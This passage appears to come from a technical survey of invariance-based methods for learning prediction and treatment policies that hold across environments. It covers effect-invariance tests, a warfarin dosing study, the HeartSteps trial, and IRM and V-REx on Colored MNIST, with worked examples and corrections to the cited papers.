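Zhang, Shen and Zhang (2026), in *Bayesian Environment Invariant Regression*, compare two explanations for each feature's association with the outcome. In one, the equation for the outcome includes the feature, with the same coefficient in every environment. In the other, that equation omits the feature, and the outcome instead helps predict the feature, with a separate coefficient in each environment. The method calculates how probable each explanation is given the data, considering all features together.

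Separate coefficients always fit at least as well as one shared coefficient in the same equation, but Bayesian calculations automatically penalise the extra flexibility. In a simplified version with equal prior odds and a prior variance of 10 for every coefficient, the penalty favours the shared explanation by a factor of about 10 with three environments and 100 with five. The method classifies a feature as unstable only if the data outweigh this factor. The data could easily do so for bilirubin, because among patients on the reduced dose, with β1 = 1, the slope of bilirubin on the reward is +1/3 in the hospital with γ_e = 1 and −1/3 in the one with γ_e = −1.

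With enough data, the method provably finds the right features under a linear model with normal noise and certain conditions. An invariant set stays invariant when features unrelated to the outcome are added, so a second selection step removes those features.

Their definition of the right features is stricter than a policy needs, and it is better suited to finding mechanisms than to choosing doses. It requires the chosen features to be independent of the noise in the equation that produces the outcome. In the dosing problem, that noise includes the effect of the hidden enzyme, so the central laboratory's enzyme measurement would not qualify, even though a policy can rely on it in every hospital.

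Malarkkan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Causally-Guided Diffusion for Stable Feature Selection*, aim at larger numbers of features. They represent a set of features by a list of numbers between 0 and 1, one per feature, which they call a mask. They first collect many plausible masks, using random choice and several standard selection methods, and favour features that score well on invariant causal prediction. A diffusion model, the kind of neural network that generates images by gradually removing noise, then learns what plausible masks look like. Finally, they sample new masks that are both plausible under this model and have a low value of

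average loss + λ × variance of the loss between environments.

One method takes the features with the highest values in each sampled mask and keeps those that appear most often. How often a feature appears also shows how certain its selection is.

The features chosen this way gave the best average performance on all 12 data sets, six for classification and six for regression, and invariant causal prediction came second on each. On a data set of credit applicants in Germany, for example, the new method had an F1 score (a measure of accuracy for which 1 is perfect) of 0.725, compared with 0.712 for invariant causal prediction and 0.680 for the Lasso. On a data set of house prices in Boston, their mean squared errors were 15.1, 16.2 and 18.1 respectively.

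We can learn little from these results about features whose correlation reverses, because Malarkkan and colleagues did not set out to reverse any correlation. They created the environments by dividing the data or transforming some features so that the distribution of the features changed. The formula can also miss a reversal, because the method trains a separate predictor in each environment, and these predictors can be equally accurate even when the feature's relation to the outcome differs. With γ_e = 1 in one hospital and γ_e = −1 in another, a predictor that uses both features and the local slope has a mean squared error of 1.5 on the reduced dose in each hospital, compared with 2.0 without bilirubin. The variance between hospitals is zero in both cases, so including bilirubin gives a better score. Only the preference for features that pass invariant causal prediction counts against including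 it, and that preference is deliberately weak.

### The warfarin study

Warfarin dosing provides a test with real patient data, because the dose people need varies widely and depends partly on two genes, CYP2C9 and VKORC1. Saengkyongam and colleagues sorted patient records into four environments. The records include the dose that eventually proved right for each patient, so the researchers could calculate the reward of any dose, including doses the patient never received, and simulate a log under an initial policy of their choice.

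The preprint divides the doses into three levels and represents each level a by m(a), the median of the correct doses within it. It gives the reward as |Y − m(a)|, the distance between the patient's correct dose Y and the median of the chosen level. As written, this formula gives the highest reward to the level farthest from the correct dose. The intended reward is presumably the negative of the distance, since the study treats higher rewards as better and its initial policy favours the level nearest to a predicted correct dose. In the first experiment, that prediction used only the patient's body mass index.

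The researchers compared their method with two baselines that ignore the environments, one that uses all features and one that chooses feature sets by estimated reward alone. Their method had no advantage on the original data, and the earlier result on pooling suggests why. If the recorded features, which include both genes, account for most of the differences between environments, an invariance test has little to remove.

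The search for ancestors of the reward in these records did not settle whether VKORC1 or the patient's recorded race is one. An earlier version of the preprint lists five pairs of features that each contain at least one likely cause, and VKORC1 is in all five. This fits what doctors know about the gene, but the test alone does not identify VKORC1 as a cause.

The second experiment replaced the two genes with an artificial feature. To make it, the researchers fitted a linear regression that predicts the correct dose from the genes, then multiplied its coefficients by a factor γ_e that differed between environments. The feature corresponds to bilirubin. The initial policy now used it together with body mass index, so the log also had the open path e → X1 → A → R.

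The invariant method beat both baselines in most of the test environments and nearly matched a policy from researchers who knew in advance which feature to exclude. The exception was the third environment, where the method failed to exclude the artificial feature after training on the other three. Saengkyongam and colleagues suggest that the feature's relation to the reward may not have differed enough among those three for the test to detect. In the dosing model, rejecting bilirubin takes about 20 patients per hospital when the coefficients are 1 and −1, but about 3,000 when they are 1 and 0.5. If the test fails to reject such a feature, the algorithm can select it because it increases the reward in training.

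A further analysis suggests that the p-value is useful beyond deciding whether to accept or reject a feature set. The researchers sorted the feature sets into four groups by training reward, so that they could compare sets with similar rewards. Within these groups, policies based on sets with higher p-values tended to earn more in the test environment. The relation was strongest in the fourth environment, where the invariant method also had its largest advantage over the baselines. An analyst choosing between accepted sets with similar training rewards could therefore prefer the one with the highest p-value.

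## Requiring only the effect of the action to be invariant

Suppose one hospital has better nursing than the others, the data don't record nursing quality, and the better nursing raises patients' reward by the same amount on either dose. No feature set is then invariant, because the hospital affects the reward directly. But the better dose for each patient is the same as at the other hospitals, because the nursing doesn't change the difference in reward between the doses.

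*Effect-Invariant Mechanisms for Policy Generalization* (Saengkyongam et al.) therefore drops the requirement that the whole distribution of reward be stable and requires only that the difference between the actions' expected rewards be stable.

### The definition and an equivalent split

Take one action, A = 0, as the baseline. Write E^{e,a}[R | X^S = x] for the expected reward in environment e when every case receives action a, among cases whose features in S have the value x. The conditional average treatment effect of action a is

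τ_e^S(x, a) = E^{e,a}[R | X^S = x] − E^{e,0}[R | X^S = x].

In the dosing problem, τ_e^S is how much better or worse patients with features x do on the full dose than on the reduced one. The set S is effect-invariant if τ_e^S is the same function in every environment. The choice of baseline action doesn't matter, because the effect of one action relative to any other is the difference between their effects relative to the baseline.

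Saengkyongam and colleagues prove that S is effect-invariant exactly when the expected reward splits into two parts:

E^{e,a}[R | X^S = x] = ψ_S(x, a) + ν_S(x, e), with ψ_S(x, 0) = 0.

The part ψ_S depends on the action but not on the environment, and ν_S depends on the environment but not on the action. The split follows from the definition if we let ν_S be the expected reward of the baseline action and ψ_S the effect. Conversely, ν_S cancels when we subtract one action's expected reward from another's, so the split implies that the effect is the same in every environment. The split doesn't limit how ν_S varies across environments, so a feature's association with the reward can weaken or reverse through ν_S without changing the best action.

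Every fully invariant set is also effect-invariant, since a stable distribution has a stable average for each action. The nursing example shows that the converse is false.

### A reversal that does no harm

The example that opens the paper has one feature, one hidden cause and two environments, e = 1 and e = −1:

U := ε_U

X := eU + ε_X

R := 2e + X + U + A(1 + X) + ε_R

The noise terms are independent and normal with variance one, and A = 1 means acting. The environment shifts the reward directly through 2e and also sets the direction of the link between U and X, as γ_e does in the dosing model. The expected value of U at X = x is therefore ex/2, which gives these expected rewards:

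| | e = 1 | e = −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Without acting | 2 + 1.5x | −2 + 0.5x |
| When acting | 3 + 2.5x | −1 + 1.5x |
| Effect of acting | 1 + x | 1 + x |

The hidden cause adds 1/2 to the slope of the reward on X in one environment and subtracts 1/2 in the other. The total slope stays positive only because X also raises the reward directly. If we delete that direct term from the reward equation, the slope without acting is 1/2 in the first environment and −1/2 in the second. The effect of acting is still 1 + x, so the best policy in both environments is to act whenever X is above −1.

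In both environments, that policy gains an average of 1.20 over never acting, while always acting gains 1.00. An analyst who excluded X because of its unstable correlation would lose 0.20 per case without gaining any protection. When Saengkyongam and colleagues tested a sample from this model, they rejected full invariance of {X} (p = 0.01) but not effect-invariance (p = 0.64).

The same reasoning helps in the earlier body weight example, where no set was invariant. If the unrecorded illness lowers the reward equally on both doses, a policy can still use weight.

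Bilirubin is different because the hidden enzyme changes what the dose does. In the two-feature model that Saengkyongam and colleagues introduced earlier, the effect of the full dose is

τ_e(x1, x2) = (β2 − β1)x2 − 2γ_e x1 / (γ_e² + 1).

The bilirubin term is −x1 in the hospital where γ_e = 1 and +x1 in the one where γ_e = −1, so no policy that relies on bilirubin can suit both. Given fitness alone, the effect of the action is (β2 − β1)x2 in every environment.

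In both models, the correlation between a feature and a hidden cause of the reward changes sign across environments. This misleads a policy only if it affects the difference in reward between actions. A feature's correlation with the reward, even measured separately for each action, is therefore not enough to decide whether to exclude it. The analyst has to compare the actions within each environment, then compare those differences across environments.

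### When effects are stable

*Testing Effect Homogeneity and Confounding in High-Dimensional Experimental and Observational Studies* (Armendariz and Huber, 2026) gives two reasons why effects can be the same at every site. Unobserved characteristics may add the same amount to the outcome under every treatment. Or they may change the effect, but have the same distribution at every site among people with the same observed features. The second explanation becomes less plausible the more the sites differ. If the sites are similar, stable effects are only weak evidence that the unobserved characteristics don't change the effect, because those characteristics may not have varied enough between sites to make a difference visible.

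Saengkyongam and colleagues write the reward as f + g_e, where the action enters only f and the environment can change g_e in any way. The observed features in f form an effect-invariant set if the hidden causes in f are independent of them and have the same distribution in every environment.

In the paper's example, the effect of acting is 1 + 0.5X2 + 0.5U1, where U1 is a hidden cause. A second hidden cause, U2, adds the same amount to the reward whether or not anyone acts, so the relationship between X2 and U2 can vary between environments without changing the effect. Given X2, the average effect is always 1 + 0.5X2. X1 and X3 are also related to U1, but that relationship varies between environments, so a policy cannot rely on them.

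Whether an effect counts as stable also depends on the scale used to measure it. *Heterogeneity-Aware Federated Causal Inference Leveraging Effect-Measure Transportability* (Cao and Yang, 2025) treats differences and ratios as separate cases. Suppose a treatment raises the recovery rate from 20% to 30% in one hospital and from 40% to 50% in another. The difference is 10 percentage points in both, but the ratio is 1.5 in the first and 1.25 in the second. Effect-invariance uses differences because a policy's value is an average of rewards.

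A drawback of the weaker condition is that an analyst who tests only the effects can miss evidence that a link is unstable. {X1, X2} is effect-invariant between hospitals with γ_e = 2 and γ_e = 0.5, so this analyst will miss that the link between enzyme and bilirubin can change. Only the variance of the reward shows this.

### What the theorem guarantees

The theorem concerns a new environment, e′, for which the learner has features but no rewards. For each effect-invariant set S, the learner estimates the effects from the training records and finds the policy that takes the action with the highest estimated effect at each value of X^S. It then averages each policy's estimated gain over the features of cases in e′ and uses the policy with the largest average.

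Under full invariance, one invariant set could be better in training and another in the new hospital. This last step solves that problem because the effects given S are the same function in both places, so the new hospital's blood tests and fitness scores are enough to rank the sets correctly there.

The worst-case criterion also has to change. The environment can shift the reward on all actions by any amount, and no policy can do anything about that. Saengkyongam and colleagues therefore measure a policy's gain over the baseline action:

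V(π) = inf over e in [e′] of (E^{e,π}[R] − E^{e,0}[R]).

Here [e′] is the set of possible environments whose features have the same distribution as in e′. In the dosing model, two hospitals with the same average fitness belong to the same set even if γ_e = 1 in one and γ_e = −1 in the other, because we cannot tell them apart from their features alone.

The theorem assumes that some set is effect-invariant in all environments, and that any set that is effect-invariant in training remains so in [e′]. The chosen policy then earns at least as much in the new environment as any fixed action. To show that it also has the best worst-case gain of all policies, the theorem needs one more assumption. Some environment e in [e′] must offer no benefit from features outside an effect-invariant set S:

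max_a τ_e(x, a) = max_a τ_e^S(x^S, a) for every x.

The rest of the proof resembles the one for full invariance. No other policy can have a larger gain in that environment than the chosen policy, whose gain is the same throughout [e′].

In the dosing model, a hospital that removes confounding would satisfy this assumption. The assumption holds automatically in the opening example because the only feature is already in an effect-invariant set.

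A still weaker condition would require only that the best action for each x be the same in every environment. With β1 = β2, hospitals with γ_e = 1 and γ_e = 0.5 meet this condition, although the effect of the full dose is −x1 in one and −0.8x1 in the other. Saengkyongam and colleagues mention this option but say it is insufficient for their theorem. One difficulty is that the learner would know which action is best for given features but not how large its gain would be in a new hospital, so it could not compare feature sets.

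### Estimating a stable effect from unstable rewards

The learner can combine records from all environments to estimate a stable effect, but comparing the pooled average rewards of the two actions can give a wrong estimate. In the opening example, suppose the initial policy acted in 80% of cases when e = 1 and in 20% when e = −1, whatever the value of X. Most records with A = 1 then come from the environment with higher rewards. At X = x, the difference between the pooled averages is 3.4 + 1.6x instead of 1 + x, so the learned policy acts whenever X is above about −2.1 and does harm when X is between about −2.1 and −1. The learner can remove this error by weighting each record by 1/π⁰ or by fitting a separate baseline reward, as a function of x, for each environment.

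Relying on a weaker assumption can also make estimates less precise. Cao and Yang compare assuming that effects are the same at every site with the stronger assumption that the expected outcome on each treatment is the same. When the stronger assumption is true, an estimator that uses it can have lower variance because it can borrow information about each treatment separately. When only the effects are stable, that estimator may be biased.

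### The Wald test

To find out which sets are effect-invariant, Saengkyongam and colleagues developed two tests for two actions. The simpler one assumes that the effect is linear in the features. It fits a regression of the form

R ≈ m_e(x) + A(b_0 + b · x^S) + A(c_{0,e} + c_e · x^S).

The term m_e(x) is the main effect, with separate coefficients for each environment. The next term is the action's effect in a reference environment. The coefficients c are interactions, which measure how much the action's effect in environment e differs from its effect in the reference environment. If S is effect-invariant, all the interactions are zero.

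In the opening example, b_0 and b are both 1 and the interactions are zero, even though the main effects differ greatly. For {X1, X2} in hospitals with γ_e = 1 and γ_e = −1, the effect's bilirubin slope is −1 in one and +1 in the other, so the interaction is 2.

If the main effect is not linear, modelling it as linear could distort the estimated interactions. The test avoids this with a method from Boruvka and colleagues. The analyst chooses a test policy that uses only S, such as a coin toss. The analyst then weights the records as in the test of full invariance and replaces A by A − 1/2. In the weighted records, A − 1/2 averages zero at every x, so it is uncorrelated with any function of the features. A wrong model of the main effect then adds noise but does not bias the estimated interactions in large samples.

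The test statistic combines the estimated interactions ĉ into one number:

T = n ĉᵀ V̂⁻¹ ĉ,

where n is the number of records and V̂/n is the estimated covariance matrix of ĉ. With a single interaction, T is the square of the estimate divided by its standard error. An estimate of 0.4 with a standard error of 0.1 gives T = 16, far above the 5% threshold of 3.84. More interactions require a higher threshold, which comes from the chi-squared distribution.

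Both the preprint and the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* version print V̂ in this formula where its inverse belongs. As printed, the formula gives a statistic that does not follow the chi-squared distribution. Both versions also give every environment its own interactions on top of a common effect, which makes one set of interactions redundant. Using a reference environment, as above, removes the redundant set.

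The Wald test uses every record, while the earlier test for full invariance used a much smaller sample drawn from the log. If doctors in the dosing model assigned doses by coin toss, the Wald test would need about 2,400 patients from each hospital to have an 80% chance of rejecting {X1, X2} when the coefficients are 1 and 0.5. The earlier test needed about 3,000 in the drawn sample alone.

### The doubly robust test

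The other test allows the effect to be any function of the features. The analyst splits the log in two, and uses one half to fit a reward model μ_e(x, a) for each environment and, if necessary, a model of the initial policy. For each record in the other half, the analyst then calculates a pseudo-outcome, a noisy estimate of the effect of acting in that one case:

O = μ_e(x, 1) − μ_e(x, 0) + A(R − μ_e(x, 1)) / π⁰(1 | x) − (1 − A)(R − μ_e(x, 0)) / π⁰(0 | x).

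Suppose a patient had a one-in-four chance of the full dose, received it, and had a reward of 0.8. If the reward model predicts 0.6 for this patient on the full dose and 0.4 on the reduced dose, the pseudo-outcome is (0.6 − 0.4) + (0.8 − 0.6)/0.25 = 1.0. A single pseudo-outcome is unreliable, but the average over patients with the same features in S equals the true effect if either the reward model or the model of the initial policy is correct.

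The last step is to test whether the average pseudo-outcome given X^S depends on the environment. One option is the generalised covariance measure, which averages the covariance between O and the environment over all values of the features. This average can be zero even if the effects differ between environments, because opposite differences at high and low bilirubin readings can cancel, as they did for the residuals when everyone received the reduced dose. In their experiments, Saengkyongam and colleagues use a weighted version, which can detect the reversal by giving high and low readings opposite weights.

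Armendariz and Huber propose another doubly robust test of the same hypothesis. Their statistic is based on the squared difference between the effect at one site and at the others, so opposite differences cannot cancel. They also point out that when some of the data are not from randomised trials, a rejection may have a different cause. For example, if doctors at one hospital took patients' frailty into account when choosing the dose but did not record it, the estimated effect there would be distorted even if the true effects were equal. They suggest comparing randomised trials with each other first, and adding the observational data only if the trials agree.

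### Error rates in simulation

Saengkyongam and colleagues tried both of their tests on the model with three features, in which {X2} is the only effect-invariant set. They used two training environments, with coefficients drawn at random between −3 and 3, and logs of 1,000 to 8,000 records from an initial policy that used all three features.

When the main effect and the effect of acting were both linear, each test wrongly rejected {X2} about 5% of the time, as intended, and the Wald test was better at rejecting the other sets. When the main effect was nonlinear, the Wald test's rate of wrong rejections stayed at about 5%, but it became much worse at rejecting unstable sets. It still did slightly better than the doubly robust test.

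When the effect of acting was nonlinear, the Wald test rejected {X2} too often, while the doubly robust test rejected it about 5% of the time. The Wald test failed because the best straight line through a curve depends on where the data lie. If the effect of a dose is the square of fitness in every hospital, the best line has a slope of 0 where average fitness is 0 and a slope of 2 where it is 1. The Wald test rejects because these slopes differ, even though the effect is the same function of fitness in every hospital, and this leads an analyst to discard a useful feature.

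### Walking suggestions in HeartSteps

Saengkyongam and colleagues applied the Wald test to data from HeartSteps V1, a 42-day trial with 37 adults of a phone app that encourages walking. Up to five times a day, the app decided at random whether to suggest a short walk, unless the user was unavailable, for example because they were already walking. The researchers kept the 27 users who had interacted with the app, who averaged about 160 decisions each, and treated each user as an environment. The reward was the logarithm of the user's step count over the next 30 minutes. On this scale, an effect is stable if a suggestion changes everyone's steps by a similar percentage, however much they usually walk.

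Four features could influence the effect of a suggestion: the time of day, the user's location, how much their steps at that time had varied over the past week, and how often they used the app. No subset passed a test of full invariance at the 5% level. That is unsurprising, since some people walk more than others for reasons the app does not record. Five subsets passed the test of effect-invariance, with these p-values:

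| Feature set | p-value |
|---|---|
| Time of day | 0.61 |
| Time of day, step variation | 0.58 |
| Step variation | 0.53 |
| Time of day, location | 0.09 |
| Time of day, location, step variation | 0.08 |

Every subset that included app use had a p-value near zero, so the relation between app use and the effect of a suggestion apparently differs from user to user. The test cannot distinguish a relation that reverses for some users from one that is stronger for some than for others. Location passed only when combined with time of day, and only narrowly. The analysis treated a user's successive decisions as independent apart from the time of day, which may have made the p-values less accurate.

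Because the trial was over, the researchers tested new policies on simulated users. They held out one user at a time, learned policies from the other 26, and fitted a linear model to the held-out user's data. They then drew 1,000 situations from that user's records and used the model to calculate the step counts under each policy.

The policy based on effect-invariant sets had a slightly higher mean and median reward than one that used all four features, and did better for 17 of the 27 users. That count alone is weak evidence, because a split at least as uneven as 17 to 10 would occur about a quarter of the time if the policies were equally good. The researchers used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which also accounts for the sizes of the differences, and got a p-value of 0.008. This p-value probably understates the uncertainty, because the test assumes that the 27 comparisons are independent,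 and any two of the training groups shared 25 of their 26 users.

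## Learning an invariant representation instead of selecting features

Searching over feature sets requires data in which each column has its own meaning. A policy that uses hospital records can leave out the bilirubin column, but images have no separate column for a property such as colour. In the Colored MNIST experiments, the network receives each digit as 14 by 14 pixels with a red and a green value for each, or 392 numbers. Every number that helps to reveal the digit's shape also helps to reveal its colour, so dropping some of them cannot separate the two. Text has the same problem because almost any word can reveal a writer's dialect.

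A causal graph of the pixels would not help either because, as Arjovsky and colleagues point out, causes and effects connect the things in front of the camera, not the pixels. They therefore compute new features from the raw input, using a function called a representation, written Φ. For the coloured digits, Φ could add the red and green values of each pixel to give a grey image, which keeps the shape and loses the colour. The learner has to find a good Φ by training, and the environment labels are its only evidence about what to discard.

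An older approach looks for features whose distribution is the same in every environment. Suppose two hospitals have γ_e = 1 and γ_e = −1, and one has fitter patients. Bilirubin has the same distribution in both but fitness does not, so this approach would keep bilirubin and discard fitness. Arjovsky and colleagues instead require the outcome to depend on the representation in the same way in every environment.

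### Invariant risk minimisation

Their method, invariant risk minimisation (IRM), splits a predictor into a representation Φ and a classifier w, which turns the computed features into a prediction. Let L_e be the average loss, or prediction error, in environment e. IRM chooses Φ and w to minimise

Σ L_e(w ∘ Φ), where w is the best possible classifier on top of Φ in every training environment.

For squared error and the usual classification loss, IRM's condition means that the expected outcome for a given value of Φ is the same in all training environments. This is weaker than full invariance because it concerns only averages, so outcomes can be noisier in one hospital than in another. But it is stricter than effect-invariance, because it is violated when better nursing at one hospital raises every patient's reward.

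Solving this problem directly is slow, because checking a single Φ means finding the best classifier in each environment. Penalising the distance between w and each environment's best classifier does not work well. If Φ shrinks an unstable feature almost to nothing, the best classifier compensates with an enormous coefficient, so the penalty jumps at exactly the point where the feature disappears. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore use a smoother penalty. Their practical version, IRMv1, chooses Φ to minimise

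Σ [ L_e(Φ) + λ (dL_e(w·Φ)/dw at w = 1)² ].

The first term is the ordinary training loss, and IRMv1 reduces to pooled training with equal weight for each environment when λ is 0. In the second term, Φ outputs the prediction itself, and w is a dummy classifier, a single number fixed at 1 that multiplies every prediction. The derivative measures whether multiplying all predictions by a slightly different number would reduce the loss in environment e, and it is zero if no such rescaling helps. Squaring it prevents a positive derivative in one environment from cancelling a negative one in another, and λ sets the weight of the penalty.

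In the dosing model, for example, take patients who received the reduced dose at random in two hospitals with γ_e = 1 and γ_e = 0.5, and let β1 = 1 and α_e = 0. Pooled training predicts a reward of X2 + 0.46 X1. With half the squared error as the loss, the derivative is E[(Φ − R)Φ], which is −0.036 in the first hospital and +0.036 in the second, so larger predictions would fit better in the first hospital and smaller ones in the second. The derivatives add up to zero, as they must where the pooled loss is lowest, but the penalty sums their squares, which is positive and pushes IRMv1 away from the pooled predictor.

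### Penalising differences in risk

Krueger and colleagues proposed a different penalty, risk extrapolation. As Zhang and colleagues describe its main version, V-REx, it minimises the training losses together with their variance across environments:

Σ L_e(f) + λ × variance of L_e(f) across environments.

If the same predictor has a much larger error in one environment than in another, it probably relies on something that varies. The predictor X2 + 0.5 X1 has a mean squared error of 1.5 in the first hospital, where γ_e = 1, and 3.5 in the second, where γ_e = −1. The predictor X2 alone has an error of 2.0 in both, so a large λ removes bilirubin (X1).

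Minimising the largest training error would be simpler, but Arjovsky and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the result is also a solution for some weighted average of the training errors. In the hospitals with γ_e = 1 and γ_e = 0.5, every such average gives bilirubin a weight between 0.4 and 0.5, whereas V-REx with a large λ reduces that weight to zero.

IRM responds to changes in the best weights across environments, and V-REx responds to changes in error. In hospitals with γ_e = 2 and γ_e = 0.5, the best weight on bilirubin is 0.4 in both, so IRM does not penalise the predictor X2 + 0.4 X1. The predictor's errors in the two hospitals are 1.2 and 1.8, so V-REx does penalise it.

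V-REx can also go wrong because of harmless differences in noise. If the hospital with γ_e = 1 recorded its outcomes less accurately, adding 0.25 to the variance of the noise, fitness alone would have an error of 2.25 there and 2.0 in the hospital with γ_e = 0.5. Making the two errors equal and as low as possible, about 1.81, requires a weight of 1/3 on bilirubin. A strong penalty would therefore keep the unstable feature to compensate for the noise. The extra noise does not affect IRM's condition.

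### The Colored MNIST result

On Colored MNIST, IRM was 70.8% accurate in training and 66.9% in testing, while a model trained on the pooled data was 17.1% accurate in testing. IRM evidently learned to rely mostly on shape, although the link between colour and label differed only slightly between the two training environments.

The 66.9% depends on using test accuracy to choose training settings, which a real application could not do. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) reports that Arjovsky and colleagues tried random settings for IRM and kept the network whose lowest accuracy across the training and test environments was highest. They picked the settings for pooled training arbitrarily. Kamath and colleagues repeated the experiment with squared error and 100 random choices of settings for each method. IRMv1 still had a clearly lower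 test loss than pooling, but the network with the best value of IRMv1's own training objective did worse in the test than a predictor that always outputs zero.

### How many environments the linear case needs

With only two training environments, a predictor can satisfy IRM's condition and still depend on an unstable feature. The predictor (2/3)X1 + (2/3)X2 does this in the hospitals with γ_e = 1 and γ_e = 0.5. Whenever it predicts h, the average reward is h in both hospitals, so it satisfies the condition. Its errors are 1.67 and 2.00, and their average is lower than the 2.00 from using fitness alone, so IRM ranks it higher. This predictor gives bilirubin more weight than pooling does.

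The table shows what happens in a hospital with γ_e = −1. The policy values use β2 = −1, as in the earlier calculations.

| Predictor | Mean squared error at γ_e = −1 | Value of the resulting policy at γ_e = −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Fitness only | 2.00 | 0.80 |
| Pooled | 3.35 | 0.36 |
| IRM with two hospitals | 4.33 | 0 |

A policy based on IRM would do no better than a coin toss there.

A third hospital solves the problem. If the predictor gives bilirubin a weight of b and fitness a weight of c, the derivative in the penalty is b²(γ_e² + 1) − bγ_e + c² − c. Unless b is zero, this is a quadratic in γ_e, so it equals zero for at most two values of γ_e. If the three hospitals have different coefficients, the derivative can therefore be zero at all of them only if b is zero, even if all three coefficients are positive.

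Arjovsky and colleagues prove a general version for linear models. Let d be the number of inputs and r the rank of Φ, which is the number of independent features it computes. If a representation satisfies the condition in at least d − r + d/r training environments, and those environments differ in sufficiently varied ways, then it satisfies the condition in all environments. The formula gives three environments for d = 2 and r = 1, and 198 for a representation of rank 196 on the 392 inputs of a coloured digit. They call the theorem pessimistic because two environments were often enough in their experiments, but they have no corresponding theorem for neural networks.

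*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2021) shows that, in a linear classification problem, IRM needs more training environments than the spurious features have dimensions. Otherwise, it can select a predictor that uses only spurious features. The paper also gives a nonlinear example in which the environments barely overlap. A flexible representation can then encode which environment a case comes from, and the predictor can perform well only in the training environments. According to Kamath and colleagues, such a predictor nearly matches IRM's performance in training, but far from the training data it does no better than pooling.

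### A non-invariant predictor that IRMv1 accepts

Kamath and colleagues found a failure of IRMv1 that adding more environments does not fix. They reduce Colored MNIST to two bits, one for the digit and one for the colour. The label is +1 or −1, and each bit equals the label except for random errors. The digit bit is wrong in 10% of cases in every environment. The colour bit is wrong in 20% of cases in one training environment, 25% in the other, and 90% in the test environment.

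For an image whose digit indicates +1, let p be the prediction when the colour agrees with the digit and q the prediction when it disagrees. For a digit that indicates −1, the predictions have the opposite signs. If k is the colour's error rate, the derivative in IRMv1's penalty is zero when

(0.9 − 0.8k)p² + (0.1 + 0.8k)q² = (0.9 − k)p + (k − 0.1)q.

The left-hand side is the average squared prediction, and the right-hand side is the average product of prediction and label. Both sides are linear in k, so if the equation holds at two error rates, it holds at all of them. The equation has four solutions. Two are the ones we would hope for, p = q = 0, which ignores the input, and p = q = 0.8, which uses only the digit. The other two are p = 0.96 with q = 0.29, and p = 0.29 with q = 0.96. When λ is very large, IRMv1 selects the solution with the lowest training loss, which is p = 0.96 with q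 = 0.29. The losses in the table are half the mean squared error.

| Predictor | p | q | Loss, colour wrong 20% | Loss, colour wrong 25% | Loss, colour wrong 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Digit only | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRMv1, very large λ | 0.96 | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |

IRMv1 relies on colour more than pooling does, and relies on it more as λ increases. Adding more environments in which the colour's error rate is below 28% changes nothing, because these environments all have the same four solutions and the same solution has the lowest loss.

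The dummy classifier doesn't expose the problem because it can only multiply both predictions by the same number. In the first environment, the average label is 0.95 when the colour agrees and 0.38 when it disagrees, so the first prediction is slightly too high and the second too low. A single multiplier cannot correct both errors, and their effects on the derivative cancel. An unrestricted classifier could correct each prediction separately, and the corrections would differ between environments. The full version of IRM therefore excludes this predictor and selects the one that uses only the digit.

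All three predictors in the table give predictions with the sign that the digit indicates, so a policy that needed only the more likely label would act the same with any of them. The size of the prediction matters to a policy that acts only when it is confident. When the colour agrees with the digit in the test environment, IRMv1 predicts 0.96 even though the two labels are equally likely.

The failure also depends on the error rates. With the original Colored MNIST rates, 25% for the digit and 10% and 20% for the colour, IRMv1 finds the predictor that uses only the digit. With the unfavourable rates, the calculation suggests that IRMv1 would do worse than pooling, but when Kamath and colleagues trained networks on coloured digits with those rates, the two methods had about the same test loss.

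### The limits of exact invariance

The full version of IRM does have a guarantee. Toyota and Fukumizu (2023), in *Out-of-Distribution Optimality of Invariant Risk Minimization*, prove that it minimises the worst-case loss under four conditions when the loss is squared error:

- Every representation that is invariant in the training environments is invariant in all environments.
- The training environments together cover all possible values of the stable features.
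- The representation has more dimensions than there are stable features.
- The distribution of the outcome given the stable features has a continuous density.

Toyota and Fukumizu define invariance by the whole distribution of the outcome given the stable features, and they allow every environment in which that distribution stays the same. This set is very wide and, like the set of confounding-removing environments in the theorem for policies, includes environments where the other features are useless. The first condition is the hardest to justify, and they leave open which training environments would satisfy it in their general setting. Their theorem also does not cover IRMv1, because it assumes an exact solution to the original problem.

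Exact invariance is also fragile in finite samples. Kamath and colleagues take three environments in which the digit mispredicts the label 25% of the time and the colour mispredicts it 10%, 20% and 30% of the time. The version of IRM with a dummy classifier and an exact constraint learns to use the digit. To imitate sampling error, they then change the digit's error rates to 24.5%, 25.5% and 25.1% and make similarly small changes to the colour's. After these changes, only the predictor that always outputs zero satisfies the constraint. A moderate penalty weight λ avoids this collapse, but there is no established way to choose it.

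No amount of data helps if the spurious feature is perfectly stable in training. In the example by Deng and Jia described earlier, the sign of one feature predicts the label perfectly in both training environments and is always wrong in the test environment. If that sign is the representation, the distribution of the label given the sign, the distribution of the sign given the label, and the loss are the same in both training environments, so the sign satisfies every invariance criterion. The feature that is also stable in the test environment predicts the label imperfectly because the label contains noise, so its training loss is higher and IRM uses the sign instead.

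Deng and Jia show that a later variant of IRM also fails, because it selects the accurate invariant predictor whose representation carries the least information. The sign takes two equally likely values and carries one bit, while the stable feature takes six values and carries about 2.6 bits. Their own method also requires labels for counterfactual examples, in which part of the input has changed. Environment labels alone don't provide this information.

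### Comparisons under common protocols

Results on Colored MNIST differ greatly when researchers choose models using only the training environments. In *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2022) tested 14 existing methods under this rule, including IRM and V-REx, holding out each of the three environments in turn. Their own method averaged 71.2% accuracy, up to 15 points more than the best existing method, which implies that the latter averaged about 56%. If that existing method matched pooled training's roughly 72% on the two easier environments, its accuracy on the reversed environment was only about 24%, compared with 50% for guessing.

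Li and colleagues trace much of this failure to validation on images in which colour still predicts the label. Their method first learns what distinguishes the environments, which is colour for coloured digits, by predicting which environment an image comes from given its label. In both the training and validation data, it then pairs each image with one that has a similar colour but the opposite label, so colour is useless for predicting the label within a pair. The method reached 69.7% accuracy in the reversed environment without using any test data to choose the model.

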